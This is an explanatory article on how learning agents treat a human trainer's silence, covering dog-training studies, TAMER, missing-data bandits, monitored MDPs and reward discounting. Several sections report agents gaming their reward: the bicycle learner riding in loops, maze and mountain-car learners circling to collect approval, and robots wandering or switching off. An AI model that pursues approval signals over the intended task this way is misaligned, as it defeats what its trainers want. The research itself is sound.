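| 8 to 12 | 19% | praise | 8.5 | 6 |
| 5 to 7 | 61% | silence | 6 | 6 |
| 0 to 4 | 19% | scolding | 3.5 | 6 |

Praise appears to lower people's scores by two and a half correct guesses, and scolding appears to raise them by as many. Silence appears to do no harm. Someone praised for 10 correct guesses has a 98% chance of doing worse the next time, so the instructor will repeatedly see what looks like confirmation of his mistaken theory that praise lowers scores.

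The illusion is even stronger when an action can only be right or wrong. Suppose a dog runs the right way 80% of the time, whatever its trainer does. After a correct run, the next can be just as good or worse, but not better. After a wrong run, the next is right 80% of the time. So praise never seems to bring an improvement, while punishment seems to work 80% of the time. If the dog were right 95% of the time, punishment would seem to work 95% of the time. A trainer who trusted this pattern would punish errors and ignore successes, and would be most convinced of this approach when the dog was already good.

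People are bad at noticing the mistake. *On the Psychology of Prediction, No. 4*, a report from the Oregon Research Institute, found that people's numerical predictions do not allow for regression to the mean. After an impressive performance, they expect the next to be about as good, so an ordinary result looks like a decline that needs explaining.

It is less clear how often the illusion changes the way people treat learners. In *Punishment Without Cause*, Notz, Boschman and Bruning (2001) tested this with a field experiment in which subordinates' performance was entirely random, so a leader who concluded that punishment worked better than reward was mistaken. The results only partly supported the hypothesis.

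The illusion could also have arisen in the dog task. With 12 entry points, the next rat will usually come from a different one, so the next run reveals almost nothing about whether the last reward or punishment worked. Yet hardly any trainers became punishment-focused. The flight instructor had years to form a theory about praise, and a few minutes may be too short for anyone to do so.

Trainers may also already believe in praise, as several of Sophie's did. In the first volunteer study by Loftin and colleagues, people with more experience training dogs were more likely to reward successes and ignore mistakes, a statistically significant relationship. Their experience had not led them to the flight instructor's conclusion. However, some came from a group devoted to positive reinforcement, so they may have learned the method from other trainers rather than from watching their dogs.

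### Praise in the classroom

School teachers probably find it easier to stay silent about good conduct than about good academic work. When a pupil answers a question, the class waits to hear whether the answer was right. When a pupil sits quietly for an hour, there is no obvious moment to praise them, but a teacher will usually respond as soon as a pupil throws a pencil case. If so, we would expect teachers to give more approval to good work than to good conduct, and most of their comments on conduct to be disapproving. To test this, an observer would have to record how often pupils behaved well without comment, as well as how often teachers spoke.

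Surveys of rewards do not show how often teachers give them. AFT's *Ask the Cognitive Scientist* reports that small rewards such as stickers and extra recess are fairly common in American schools, and that in one survey 70% of young adults said their elementary school teachers had used candy as a reward. That figure counts a teacher who handed out candy twice a year the same as one who did it every day. It also depends on memory and does not separate rewards for academic work from rewards for conduct.

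The same article describes formal schemes for each. In New York City, fourth-grade students were to receive $5 for every standardised test they took and up to $25 for a perfect score. In Tucson, high school juniors from low-income areas were to receive up to $25 a week for attendance. A teacher might never mention that a student turned up to school, because students are expected to. A payment promised in advance continues after attendance has become routine, because it does not depend on anyone finding the behaviour remarkable. These schemes use reward as an incentive and follow a fixed rule, so the institutions running them may behave quite differently from the people Ho and colleagues studied, who chose their feedback one step at a time.

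Teachers may also withhold rewards on purpose. Ho and colleagues discuss a review by Deci, Koestner and Ryan, which found that outside rewards can weaken people's own interest in an activity. Positive feedback reduced motivation when people felt it was meant to control them, but increased it when they took it as information about their competence. A teacher who knows this research might well approve of a child reading for pleasure but say nothing, to protect the child's interest rather than because the teacher is tired or expects little from praise.

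### Reluctance to criticise

Other motives would push trainers towards the reward-focused strategy. Many people dislike telling others that they have done badly, and a trainer may feel sorry for a learner that keeps failing.

Comparisons between learners of different appearance give little evidence that sympathy affects how people train. In the studies by Loftin and colleagues, trainers focused on reward in 14% of sessions with the dog, 10% with the robot, 9% with the snake and 12% with the arrow, and the differences were not statistically significant. Among people who had never trained a dog, a larger share seemed to focus on reward with the dog than with the robot. Loftin and colleagues suggest empathy as a possible reason but describe this evidence as weak.

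In some sessions, they also made the dog cry out when the trainer punished it. With a $0.25 bonus for good training, 24% of sessions with the crying dog were reward-focused (6 of 25), compared with 14% of sessions with a silent dog (25 of 178). With a $0.75 bonus, the figures were 24% (11 of 46) and 10% (5 of 52). Both differences are in the expected direction, which mildly supports the sympathy explanation.

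But the groups with the crying dog were small, and the tests found no significant differences in strategy (p = 0.25 with the smaller bonus and p = 0.35 with the larger one). The test for the smaller bonus compared the crying dog with a dog whose accuracy appeared on the screen, not with the ordinary silent one. Loftin and colleagues could not check whether participants had their speakers on. They conclude at one point that the cry made people more likely to use reward-focused training, but their results don't support this.

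Participants in the first experiment by Ho and colleagues used reward and punishment about equally, with an average response of −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, so sympathy did not stop them from punishing. They seem to have thought that punishment was hard on a dog. When asked about one shock followed by two lots of praise, 20 of the 39 said the dog would prefer to be left alone, and 16 said it would prefer the feedback. They knew that the dogs were not real, so trainers who work with live animals or with children may be more reluctant to punish.

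## What goes wrong when silence is scored as zero or skipped?

A learner that cannot tell why its trainer is silent can go wrong whether it scores the silence as zero or skips it. This can happen even in one-step tasks like the dog's, where an action affects only the feedback it gets.

Of the two comparison algorithms that Loftin and colleagues built, M+0 scores silence as zero and M−0 skips it. Both score a run by adding up its presses, with +1 for a reward and −1 for a punishment, and then average the scores for each edge. Every average starts at 0, and the dog always runs to the edge with the highest average. Suppose a trainer rewards four correct runs to an edge with one press each and then watches six more in silence. M−0 ignores the silent runs, so the edge's average stays at 1.0. M+0 counts them as zeros, so the average drops to 0.4.

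### Praise that wears off

Many learning algorithms use a fixed step size instead of a plain average, so that recent feedback counts for more. With a step size of 0.1, the rule is

new value = old value + 0.1 × (feedback − old value)

When the feedback is 0, this update multiplies the old value by 0.9. Suppose praise has raised the value of the correct edge to 1.0, while a wrong edge has a value of 0.2, about what two mistaken rewards would give it. The trainer now stops praising correct runs. The correct edge's value falls to 0.206 after 15 silent runs and to 0.185 after 16. The dog then runs to the wrong edge, although the trainer approved of all 16 runs.

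The damage depends on what the trainer does next. If the trainer punishes the wrong run, the wrong edge falls to 0.08 and the dog goes back to the correct one. Eight more silent runs bring the correct edge just below 0.08, the dog makes the same mistake again, and a second punishment pushes the wrong edge below zero. The correct edge never falls below zero, so the trainer has to correct only two mistakes. But if the trainer has stopped giving feedback, each silent run lowers whichever edge the dog has just chosen, and the dog alternates between the correct edge and the wrong one.

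A plain average falls more slowly during silence if the trainer has already rewarded the action many times. M+0's value for an action drops below 0.2 after five silences if the trainer has rewarded it once, but only after 81 silences if the trainer has rewarded it 20 times.

Silence alone cannot make M+0 abandon a praised edge in the dog task. It shrinks a positive average but never to zero, so the praised edge still ranks above any edge the dog has not tried. Because the dog always picks the edge with the highest average, it never builds up a positive value for a second one. A rival like the one above can arise only if the learner sometimes tries other actions, as many learners do to find better ones.

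A praised edge can still lose value when silence is given a positive score. Loftin and colleagues discuss, but did not test, a version of M+0 for punishment-focused trainers that would score silence somewhat lower than a reward. If silence were worth 0.5, the edge's value would fall from 1.0 towards 0.5 as silent runs accumulated, even though silence from such a trainer is a sign that the dog is right.

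### One mistaken punishment

Scoring silence as zero does no harm if the trainer punishes every mistake. The wrong edges go to −1 and the correct edge stays at 0, even without praise. Untried edges are also at 0, so the dog may run to each wrong one once before being punished for it. After at most three mistakes at an entry point, the correct edge has the highest value. M−0 gets the same result, because skipping silent runs leaves the correct edge at its starting value of 0.

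A single mistake by the trainer changes this. Suppose a rat comes from the left and the dog runs left for the first time, but the trainer accidentally presses punish. The left edge drops to −1. The dog then tries the other three edges, and the trainer correctly punishes each choice. All four edges are now at −1, so if the program breaks ties at random, the dog may pick any of them.

Under M−0, this tie never breaks unless the trainer praises the dog. Silence after a correct run changes nothing, and another −1 after a wrong run leaves that edge's average at −1. Under M+0, the next correct run raises the left edge's average to −1/2, which is already the highest value, and further silent runs raise it to −1/3, −1/4 and so on.

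M+0 can therefore only partly repair the mistake. The average rises towards zero without reaching it, so a correct action with one mistaken punishment always ranks below an action the learner has not tried. With four edges, the dog makes at most three more mistakes before it returns to the right one, but with hundreds of possible actions, the learner would have to try all the others first.

A late mistake by the trainer also does less damage under M+0. If the trainer mistakenly punishes the dog after 50 silent correct runs, the average falls only to −1/51 (about −0.02), still well above the punished edges. M−0 has no record of those 50 runs, so the value drops from 0 to −1, level with the punished edges.

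Even infrequent slips like these can matter. If a trainer mistakenly punishes 5% of correct runs, there is a 46% chance that they will punish the first correct run from at least one of the 12 entry points. If the trainer never praises, one such punishment is enough to keep M−0 from settling on a fully correct policy.

### The two learners with real trainers

Loftin and colleagues compared M+0 and M−0 with their own algorithm, SABL, in the first of their two volunteer studies. Of the 126 participants, 71 finished training at least one dog. The dog reached a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions with SABL, 17% with M−0 and 19% with M+0. SABL's lead over each of the others was statistically significant.

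In this study, Loftin and colleagues set SABL to assume a balanced trainer, one who is equally likely to stay silent after correct and incorrect runs. Silence carries no information under that assumption, so SABL skips it just as M−0 does. SABL's lead must therefore have come from something other than its ability to use silence as evidence.

One possible source is how the algorithms handle repeated presses. SABL counts only the last press for each run, so a trainer who presses punish by mistake can correct it at once by pressing reward. M−0 and M+0 add the presses, so the same correction only brings the total to 0, and three mistaken presses of reward take three presses of punish to cancel. Loftin and colleagues did not test this difference separately.

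The comparison between M−0 and M+0 is a better test of how to treat silence, and their results differed by only two percentage points. However, the dog task was unlikely to show much of a difference. Both algorithms start from the same total for each edge, rewards minus punishments. M+0 divides it by the number of runs to that edge, and M−0 by the number of those runs that received feedback. Neither division changes the total's sign. Given the same history, the two algorithms therefore favour the same edge, or the same tied edges, unless all four averages are negative. That requires a trainer who punishes and hardly ever praises, which was rare among the volunteers. The choice between zero and skipping could still matter in other tasks or with other trainers.

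### TAMER and weaker praise

M−0 is a simplified version of TAMER, a method for learning a model of the trainer's feedback (Knox and Stone, 2009, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*). At each step, the program adds up any feedback that has arrived since the last step. If the total is not zero, the program corrects the model by a fraction of the difference between the total and the model's prediction. It then chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback.

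If the feedback totals zero, the program does not update the model. Knox and Stone's reasons are that the trainer may not be paying attention, or may have stopped giving feedback because the learner is already good enough.

If the agent skips silence, a trainer can stop giving feedback without changing what the agent has learned. Nine people used TAMER to train Tetris players, which cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the player further. From the sixth game on, most of the players kept the policy they had. If silence had counted as zero, every silent move would have lowered the predicted feedback for the moves the player had learned to prefer.

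Knox and Stone also claim that TAMER, unlike several other algorithms, does not unlearn in Tetris. Their evidence comes from training that one of them did, because most participants stopped once they were satisfied and so could not show what happens when feedback continues but becomes weaker.

A robot test in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* shows this. The robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot with a camera, had to stay still whenever it could see a pink ball and drive forward when it could see only a cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay still by showing it the ball alone and giving many rewards in quick succession, which TAMER adds up into one large signal. The trainer then showed it the cylinder alone and taught it to drive forward. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it a single reward for this, and it drove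 forward.

For example, suppose the model predicts feedback of 5 for staying and 4 for driving forward, and moves each prediction 0.3 of the way toward the feedback it receives. A single reward of 1 for staying is 4 less than predicted, so the prediction falls to 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.8, which makes driving forward the better choice. The trainer meant to confirm the behaviour, but the reward worked as a punishment because it was smaller than the earlier ones.

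The robot made this mistake consistently, although the scenario was designed to demonstrate the problem. Tapering praise caused the unlearning. If the trainer had pressed nothing, TAMER would have skipped the step and the robot would have stayed. With TAMER, a trainer who praises a mastered behaviour less and less warmly, as Ho and colleagues' participants did with their dog, could therefore do more harm than one who stops abruptly. The algorithm proposed in the paper with the robot demonstration avoids this, because any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

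Complete silence can still be a problem for TAMER when the trainer moves on to teach something else. In another test, the robot had to travel back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The trainer taught it how to behave around the ball, then around the cylinder. By the end, TAMER had lost some of what it had learned about the ball, and the robot drifted off course on its way there. Across the tests, TAMER tended to forget earlier decisions unless the trainer gave feedback on them again. Its model generalises between similar situations, so feedback on a new behaviour can alter what it learned about an old one, and if the trainer stays silent about the old behaviour, no feedback offsets the change. M−0 avoids this because it keeps a separate average for each situation.

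Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, suggest that trainers change how they reward the same behaviour as training goes on. In their example, a dog has to jump and touch a circle on a wall. The trainer first rewards it for approaching the wall, but later gives fewer and weaker rewards for that and saves the large ones for touching the circle. They therefore recommend algorithms that give more weight to recent feedback. This works if the praise has weakened because approaching the wall is no longer enough, but if it has weakened because the dog has mastered what the trainer wants, the algorithm will lower the value of a behaviour that the trainer still approves of.

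### Comments as a biased sample

In the dog task, running to a given edge is always right or always wrong for a given entry point, but in other tasks the same action can be right one time and wrong the next, for reasons the learner cannot observe. Suppose an office robot brings people coffee, which they want 80% of the time. They praise 10% of the correct cups and criticise 90% of the wrong ones. Over 1,000 cups, that makes 80 positive comments and 180 negative ones, so if silence is skipped, coffee seems to be right only 31% of the time.

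This bias can change which action looks best only if people comment at different rates on different drinks. If the rates are the same for every drink, all the drinks look worse than they are, but the most popular one still ranks first. Suppose the robot starts to offer tea, which people want only 60% of the time. Because tea is new, they comment on 90% of the cups, whether or not they wanted tea.

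| Per 1,000 cups | Coffee | Tea |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 600 |
| Praise | 80 | 540 |
| Criticism | 180 | 360 |
| Silence | 740 | 100 |
| Positive share of comments | 31% | 60% |
| Value under M−0 | −0.38 | +0.20 |
| Value under M+0 | −0.10 | +0.18 |

Both algorithms would switch to tea, although coffee is the better choice. Some of the evidence on trainers suggests that people stop praising what the learner has long done well. If they do, the bias will be greatest for the actions it has mastered.

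Statisticians treat this as a missing-data problem, and the remedy depends on why the data are missing. *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* (Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues, 2024) examines this dependence for bandits, tasks in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only that option's result.

If results go missing completely at random, as in a power cut, the learner can safely skip the gaps and will only learn more slowly. The theoretical limit on how much reward it loses while learning grows with 1/√γ, where γ is the chance of seeing a result, so seeing one result in four doubles the limit. M−0's rule of skipping silence therefore suits a trainer who looks away at random.

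Sometimes the gaps in feedback depend on something the learner can record. People might comment less in the evening, when they also want less coffee. The robot can average the morning and evening comments separately, then weight each average by the number of cups it serves at that time. Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that a learner that ignores such information can, in the worst case, keep losing reward at a constant rate however long it runs.

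Silent approval is an example of data missing not at random, the hardest kind of missing data, because the result itself affects whether the learner sees it. The coffee robot underrates coffee because its satisfied customers are the ones who stay quiet. Mahrooghi and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which a system overrates a recommended article because people who find it irrelevant leave the site without giving feedback.

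If the robot's designer knows how often people comment, they can correct the estimate with inverse-probability weighting. Each piece of praise counts as ten correct cups, because people praise one in ten, and each criticism counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.11, wrong cups. The 80 pieces of praise then represent 800 correct cups and the 180 criticisms represent 200 wrong ones, which gives the true figure of 80%. The method is sensitive to errors in the rates, especially when a rate is low. If the designer believed that people praised 20% of correct cups, the estimate would fall to 67%.

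The designer cannot work out the rates from the comments alone. The 80 pieces of praise, 180 criticisms and 740 silences would also fit an office where only 20% of the cups are right, if people praised 40% of the correct cups and criticised 22.5% of the wrong ones. Any accuracy from 8% to 82% is consistent with these counts.

Extra information can settle the matter. The robot could ask people about a random sample of cups. It could also use something it always sees, such as whether a cup comes back empty. Suppose people finish 90% of the cups they wanted and 30% of those they didn't:

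| Per 1,000 cups | Praise | Criticism | All cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 72 | 54 | 780 |
| Not empty | 8 | 126 | 220 |

Let x be the number of correct cups that each piece of praise stands for, and y the number of wrong cups that each criticism stands for. Then

72x + 54y = 780

8x + 126y = 220

The solution is x = 10 and y = 1.11, so people praise 10% of correct cups and criticise 90% of wrong ones. The robot has calculated both rates without knowing how many of the cups that received no feedback were correct.

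The calculation relies on an assumption that Mahrooghi and colleagues also make: once we know whether the coffee was right, the chance of a comment does not depend on whether the cup came back empty. The assumption would fail if people who politely finish coffee they did not want are also less likely to complain about it.

Filling in the gaps from similar cases is riskier. *Contextual Bandit with Missing Rewards* (2020) describes a method that groups similar situations and uses the groups to estimate missing rewards. The method did better than a standard one on several real datasets, but Mahrooghi and colleagues point out that earlier work of this kind assumes that rewards go missing at random. If most of the comments the robot receives are complaints, it will fill in most silences as complaints too.

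### Hidden rewards

More recent work gives the learner a separate symbol for a missing reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) builds on a framework in which every action has a reward, but a "monitor" determines whether the learner sees it. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task in terms of states, actions and rewards.) The monitor can be a human supervisor. If the supervisor leaves the room, the learner no longer sees the rewards, but the task stays the same.

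A trainer's silence is different from the zeros in a task where most rewards are zero. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes hidden rewards from sparse ones, which the learner always sees even though few are informative. M+0 treats silence as if it were a sparse reward, with a real score of zero.

The framework assumes a truthful monitor, one that either reveals the true reward or hides it. A trainer who never presses the wrong button is truthful in this sense, even if they rarely praise. But truthfulness doesn't remove the bias in the coffee example, where all 260 comments were accurate and the resulting figure was still 31%.

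If a trainer never praises, the learner's reward estimates may also stay inaccurate. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) lists conditions that guarantee these estimates will become accurate. One is that the learner has some chance of seeing the reward for every action in every situation. A trainer who only punishes doesn't meet this condition, because the learner never sees the reward for a correct action.

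Kazemipour and colleagues designed their algorithm to handle rewards that the learner can never see. The learner tries an action with a hidden reward for a while, then assumes the worst about it. In their illustration, going up leads to gold, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the learner can never find out which. After enough attempts, the learner rules out going left and takes the gold.

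That caution would backfire with a dog trainer who only punishes. The correct edge is the only one that never gets feedback, so the algorithm would eventually give it the lowest possible reward, −1, and rate it no higher than the three punished edges. Scoring silence as zero would work better for this trainer.

In the dog task, a little praise would prevent this, because a correct edge is always correct and one accurate reward reveals its value. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm includes a second procedure that seeks out rewards the learner has not yet seen. If the trainer praised 10% of correct runs, the dog would need an average of ten correct runs to an edge to get its first reward there.

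The learner may also be able to reveal a hidden reward. *Beyond Optimism* gives two examples, pressing a button that turns on monitoring but carries a penalty, and asking a human expert. A learner that avoids every such penalty may never find the best policy. A robot with a quiet trainer can likewise ask whether its last action was right, though this takes some of the trainer's time. If the robot picks at random which actions to ask about, the answers also show how often the trainer stays silent about correct ones, a rate the coffee robot's designer could not get from the comments.

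## Why does one-sided feedback cause more trouble when actions have consequences?

In the dog task, the learner can judge each run on its own. In most tasks, however, an action also affects what the learner can do next. For example, a robot that turns into the wrong corridor has to come back before it can reach the kitchen. Learners in such tasks usually add up the feedback they expect over many steps, so a small mistake in how they score silence grows with each step.

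### Return and discounting

The total that a learner tries to maximise is its *return*:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the feedback for the current action, r₁ is the feedback for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the learner is *myopic*, meaning it considers only the feedback for the current action, as TAMER does. At γ = 0.9, feedback ten steps away counts for 35% of its value, and at γ = 0.99 it counts for 90%. At γ = 1 all feedback counts in full. A learner that receives the same feedback c at every step forever has a return of c/(1 − γ), which is 10c at γ = 0.9 and 100c at γ = 0.99.

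It also matters whether the task can end. An *episodic* task stops when the learner reaches certain states, such as a goal, and then starts again. Feedback in the new episode does not count towards the return from the old one. A *continuing* task goes on indefinitely.

### Giving up and wandering

Suppose a robot is six steps from its goal. Its wheels slip, so one step in five goes wrong whatever it tries to do. The trainer punishes each wrong step with −1 and says nothing after the others, which the program scores as 0. The task ends when the robot arrives or switches itself off, and future rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

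Each step brings an average reward of −0.2, so the expected total for the trip is −1.2. Switching off at once gives 0, so the robot will switch off, even though the trainer would have approved of most of its steps.

The designer might notice that this trainer's silence usually means approval and score each silent step as +0.3. The average reward per step is then 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 1 = +0.04.

| Score for silence | Average per step | Switch off at once | Reach the goal in 6 steps | Wander for 60 steps |
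|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 0 | −1.2 | −12 |
| +0.3 | +0.04 | 0 | +0.24 | +2.4 |

The robot now prefers moving to switching off, but it gets more reward by wandering than by arriving. Without a separate reward for arriving, no score for silence makes the direct trip the best choice. If silence scores below +0.25, the average step has a negative reward and the robot switches off, while any higher score makes the average positive and the robot wanders. At exactly +0.25, the average is zero and the robot has no preference.

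The wandering figures are based on a trainer who punishes only one wandering step in five. An attentive trainer would punish more. If the robot shuffles forwards and backwards, half its steps are retreats, and a trainer who punishes every retreat makes each pair of steps worth 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. Shuffling becomes worthwhile when the trainer punishes fewer than about 46% of the retreats, which could easily happen if the trainer is tired or inattentive.

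### Why it matters whether the task can end

Raising the score for silence added 0.24 to the robot's average score per step, wherever it was going. Knox and Stone (2014) point out in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that, in a continuing task, adding the same amount c to every step would raise every policy's return by c/(1 − γ), so the best policy would stay the best.

In an episodic task, a constant added to every reward accumulates until the episode ends, so its total effect grows with the episode's length. A positive constant therefore encourages the learner to delay the ending, while a negative one encourages it to finish quickly, whether the outcome is good or bad.

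The designer could remove this effect by crediting the learner with c for every step after the episode ends, forever. The program can do this by adding a lump sum at the end, which is 0.3/0.01 = 30 when c = 0.3 and γ = 0.99. Knox and Stone mention a positive reward after the end as a possible remedy but do not test it. For the slipping robot, it would stop the wandering but bring back the giving up, because subtracting 0.3 from every step, including those after the end, does not change which behaviour is best, and it makes silence worth 0 again and each punishment −1.3.

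### Extra rewards that cancel

Designers faced a similar problem when they added rewards to programmed tasks to speed up learning. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm describe a learner that had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for progress towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in a loop and collected the reward each time it headed towards the goal.

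Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, show that well-known failures of reward shaping come from extra rewards that lack a particular form. The safe form is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state the learner leaves, s′ is the state it enters, and Φ is a *potential*, a number that the designer assigns to each state. For example, Φ could be minus the number of steps to the goal. At γ = 1, a step closer then earns +1 and a step away earns −1.

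Suppose the learner goes from A to B to C and back to A. At γ = 1, its extra reward is

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the loop yields no extra reward. With discounting, the extra reward over n steps adds up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), because the potentials in between cancel. The first term is zero if the task ends in a state with potential 0, and it shrinks towards zero as n grows in a continuing task with γ below 1. That leaves only −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the learner does next.

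The theorem guarantees that adding the extra reward does not change which policies are optimal. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other form of extra reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task.

The guarantee doesn't cover learning speed. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that instead starts with the potentials added to its initial value estimates. A good potential therefore gives the learner a head start, and the learner can correct for a bad one with experience.

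A trainer who judges steps by whether they bring the learner closer to the goal gives feedback much like F, provided that the trainer comments on both kinds of step. Silence on either side breaks the cancellation:

| Training strategy | Step towards the goal | Step back | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Reward-focused | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Punishment-focused | 0 | −1 | −1 |

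The bicycle's extra reward had the reward-focused pattern. The punishment-focused pattern discourages loops, but it also discourages necessary detours. Suppose a robot is four steps from its goal, with a wall in the way, and must back up two steps to get round it. The program gives a reward of 1 for arriving, and the trainer gives −1 for every step that increases the distance to the goal. The robot loses 2 for backing up and gets no credit for regaining the ground, so the trip totals −1, and the robot scores higher by staying where it is. A balanced trainer would have given −2 for the retreat and +6 for the six steps of progress that followed. That total of +4 depends only on where the robot started, so the detour doesn't reduce it.

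If the designer knows that the trainer is punishment-focused, scoring silence as +1 makes a round trip worth zero, because the silent step forwards cancels the punished step back. This works only if the trainer punishes every retreat. If one retreat in ten goes unpunished, that retreat also scores +1, and the average round trip is worth 1 − 0.9 + 0.1 = +0.2, so the agent again gains reward by going back and forth.

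### Do real trainers create loops?

Knox and Stone call a loop with more positive than negative feedback a *positive circuit*. In an episodic task without discounting (γ = 1), a learner can earn unlimited return by repeating such a loop, so no finite reward for reaching the goal can exceed it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, they tested whether trainers' feedback contains these loops.

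They first used feedback that 19 people had given in an earlier study of mountain car, a task in which a simulated car must accelerate back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They modelled each person's feedback and used the models' predictions to reward new learners at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each learner practised for 4,000 episodes, and each episode stopped after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

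At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible score over the last 500 episodes, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. Yet every model predicted more reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the learners had become better at collecting approval even as they got worse at the task. Knox and Stone watched five of the learners at γ = 1, and all five were circling.

The 19 trainers had originally taught a myopic learner and may have adapted their feedback to it. For a second experiment, Knox and Stone therefore had Mechanical Turk workers train learners that already used the discount factor being tested. Each learner was a simulated robot in a maze of 30 squares that had to find water at least 19 moves from the start. Training stopped after five arrivals at the water or 300 steps. The robot had a map of the maze and updated its plan about 40 times per step, so it usually came close to maximising the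 return it predicted, and poor planning was unlikely to explain a failure to reach the water.

Knox and Stone kept data from 42 people, with 7 to 10 at each discount factor (γ). Robots trained at a higher γ were less likely to reach the water all five times. The difference was statistically significant between γ = 0 and γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) and between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03), but not between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7.

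At each discount factor (γ), every trainer whose robot never reached the water had given a higher ratio of positive to negative feedback than any trainer whose robot reached it. Trainers also seem to have adapted their feedback to the learner. All ten at γ = 0 gave mostly positive feedback, but most of those at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 gave mostly negative feedback. A trainer at γ = 0.9 wrote that the reward key got little response and "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

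Of the 42 trainers, 35 (83%) gave feedback that contained at least one positive circuit. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* gives 66.7% for the same experiment, but Knox and Stone elsewhere report that figure as the share of trainers whose feedback was mostly positive, so it is probably a mistake.

The mountain-car models ignored steps without feedback, while the maze robot's model counted them as 0. Circling is a risk either way, but once the trainer stops praising a loop, a model that ignores silence keeps predicting praise for it, while one that counts silence as 0 gradually predicts less.

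### Short-sighted learning

A myopic learner gains nothing from a loop beyond the feedback for its next step. Before Knox and Stone's work, designers had already built fairly short-sighted learners for human trainers, apparently without noticing the pattern. Knox and Stone observe that the discount factor, γ, is rarely below 0.9 with programmed rewards. Earlier systems with human trainers had used 0, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9. One used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so feedback one second ahead counted for 13% as much as immediate feedback.

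The slipping robot shows why a lower γ helps. With silence scored as +0.3, wandering forever is worth 0.04/(1 − γ), or 4 at γ = 0.99 and 0.4 at γ = 0.9. A reward of +1 from the trainer on arrival is enough to end the wandering at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.99.

A myopic learner makes more work for the trainer because it can't work back from a reward at the goal to the steps that led there. The trainer has to make the right action look best at every step, and the learner learns what to do in each place but not what the trainer is trying to achieve.

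### Making the task continue

Knox and Stone's other remedy is to let the learner experience an episodic task as continuing. They repeated the maze experiment with one change. When the robot reached the water, it went back to the start and later feedback still counted towards its return, so reaching the water no longer cut it off from future praise.

They recruited 25 people for each discount factor and kept data from 107 in all. Performance was now similar at every γ below 1. The rate of complete success was highest at γ = 0.99, but the difference from the lower values was not statistically significant. Trainers who gave more positive feedback no longer did worse.

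Far-sighted robots also seemed to have learned where the goal was. Knox and Stone took the robots that had reached the water five times and started each one from ten different squares off the best route. Of the 19 trained at γ = 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten. When Knox and Stone blocked the best route, 9 of those 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. Some robots may have visited the off-route squares more often during training, so the first test isn't a perfectly fair comparison.

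The success depended on a maze small enough for the robot to update its estimates for every square many times per step. In a larger task, a learner usually has to concentrate its updates on states near its current one. When Knox and Stone tested such a learner in the continuing maze at γ = 0.99, it took an average of 272 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 for the learner that updated every square. They explain that all estimates begin at 0 and feedback is mostly positive, so the squares around the robot soon have higher estimates than those it hasn't updated, and the robot stays near them.

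Scoring silence as positive would probably make this worse, because even squares where the trainer said nothing would gain value. Punishment-only feedback with silence scored as 0 should instead give the robot a reason to explore, because familiar squares would look no better than unfamiliar ones, and often worse.

Making mountain car a continuing task also helped only partly. It improved performance at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, by 153 steps per episode at γ = 0.99, but far-sighted learners still did much worse than short-sighted ones.

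### Is there evidence that punishment makes learners give up?

Most of this evidence concerns largely positive feedback, and it can't simply be reversed to cover trainers who mostly punish. In the original maze, the robot could end an episode only by reaching the water. If every step brings negative feedback, the robot receives the least by getting there as soon as possible. Knox and Stone describe giving only negative feedback as a simple but counterintuitive way to teach this task. The seven trainers whose feedback contained no positive circuit fit that account, since all gave less than 0.63 units of positive feedback for each unit of negative.

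A robot can escape criticism without reaching the water only if the episode can end some other way. In a later experiment, Knox and Stone added a black pit closer to the start than the water. In the episodic version, falling into the pit also ended the episode. They argue that a trainer who gave only negative feedback would probably teach the robot to head for the pit repeatedly, because that would stop the criticism soonest.

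The experiment supports this only indirectly. The 59 participants whose data Knox and Stone kept could mix praise and criticism as they liked, and the paper does not report separate results for those who only criticised. Among robots that updated every square, the continuing version was far more successful than the episodic one (p < 0.0001). In the episodic version, less positive feedback was still associated with more success, but the association was only marginally significant (p = 0.10). Trainers again gave more positive feedback in the continuing version than in the episodic one, but the difference was smaller than in the original maze. Knox and Stone suspect that the smaller difference is connected to the pit, because constant criticism no longer taught the robot to find the water.

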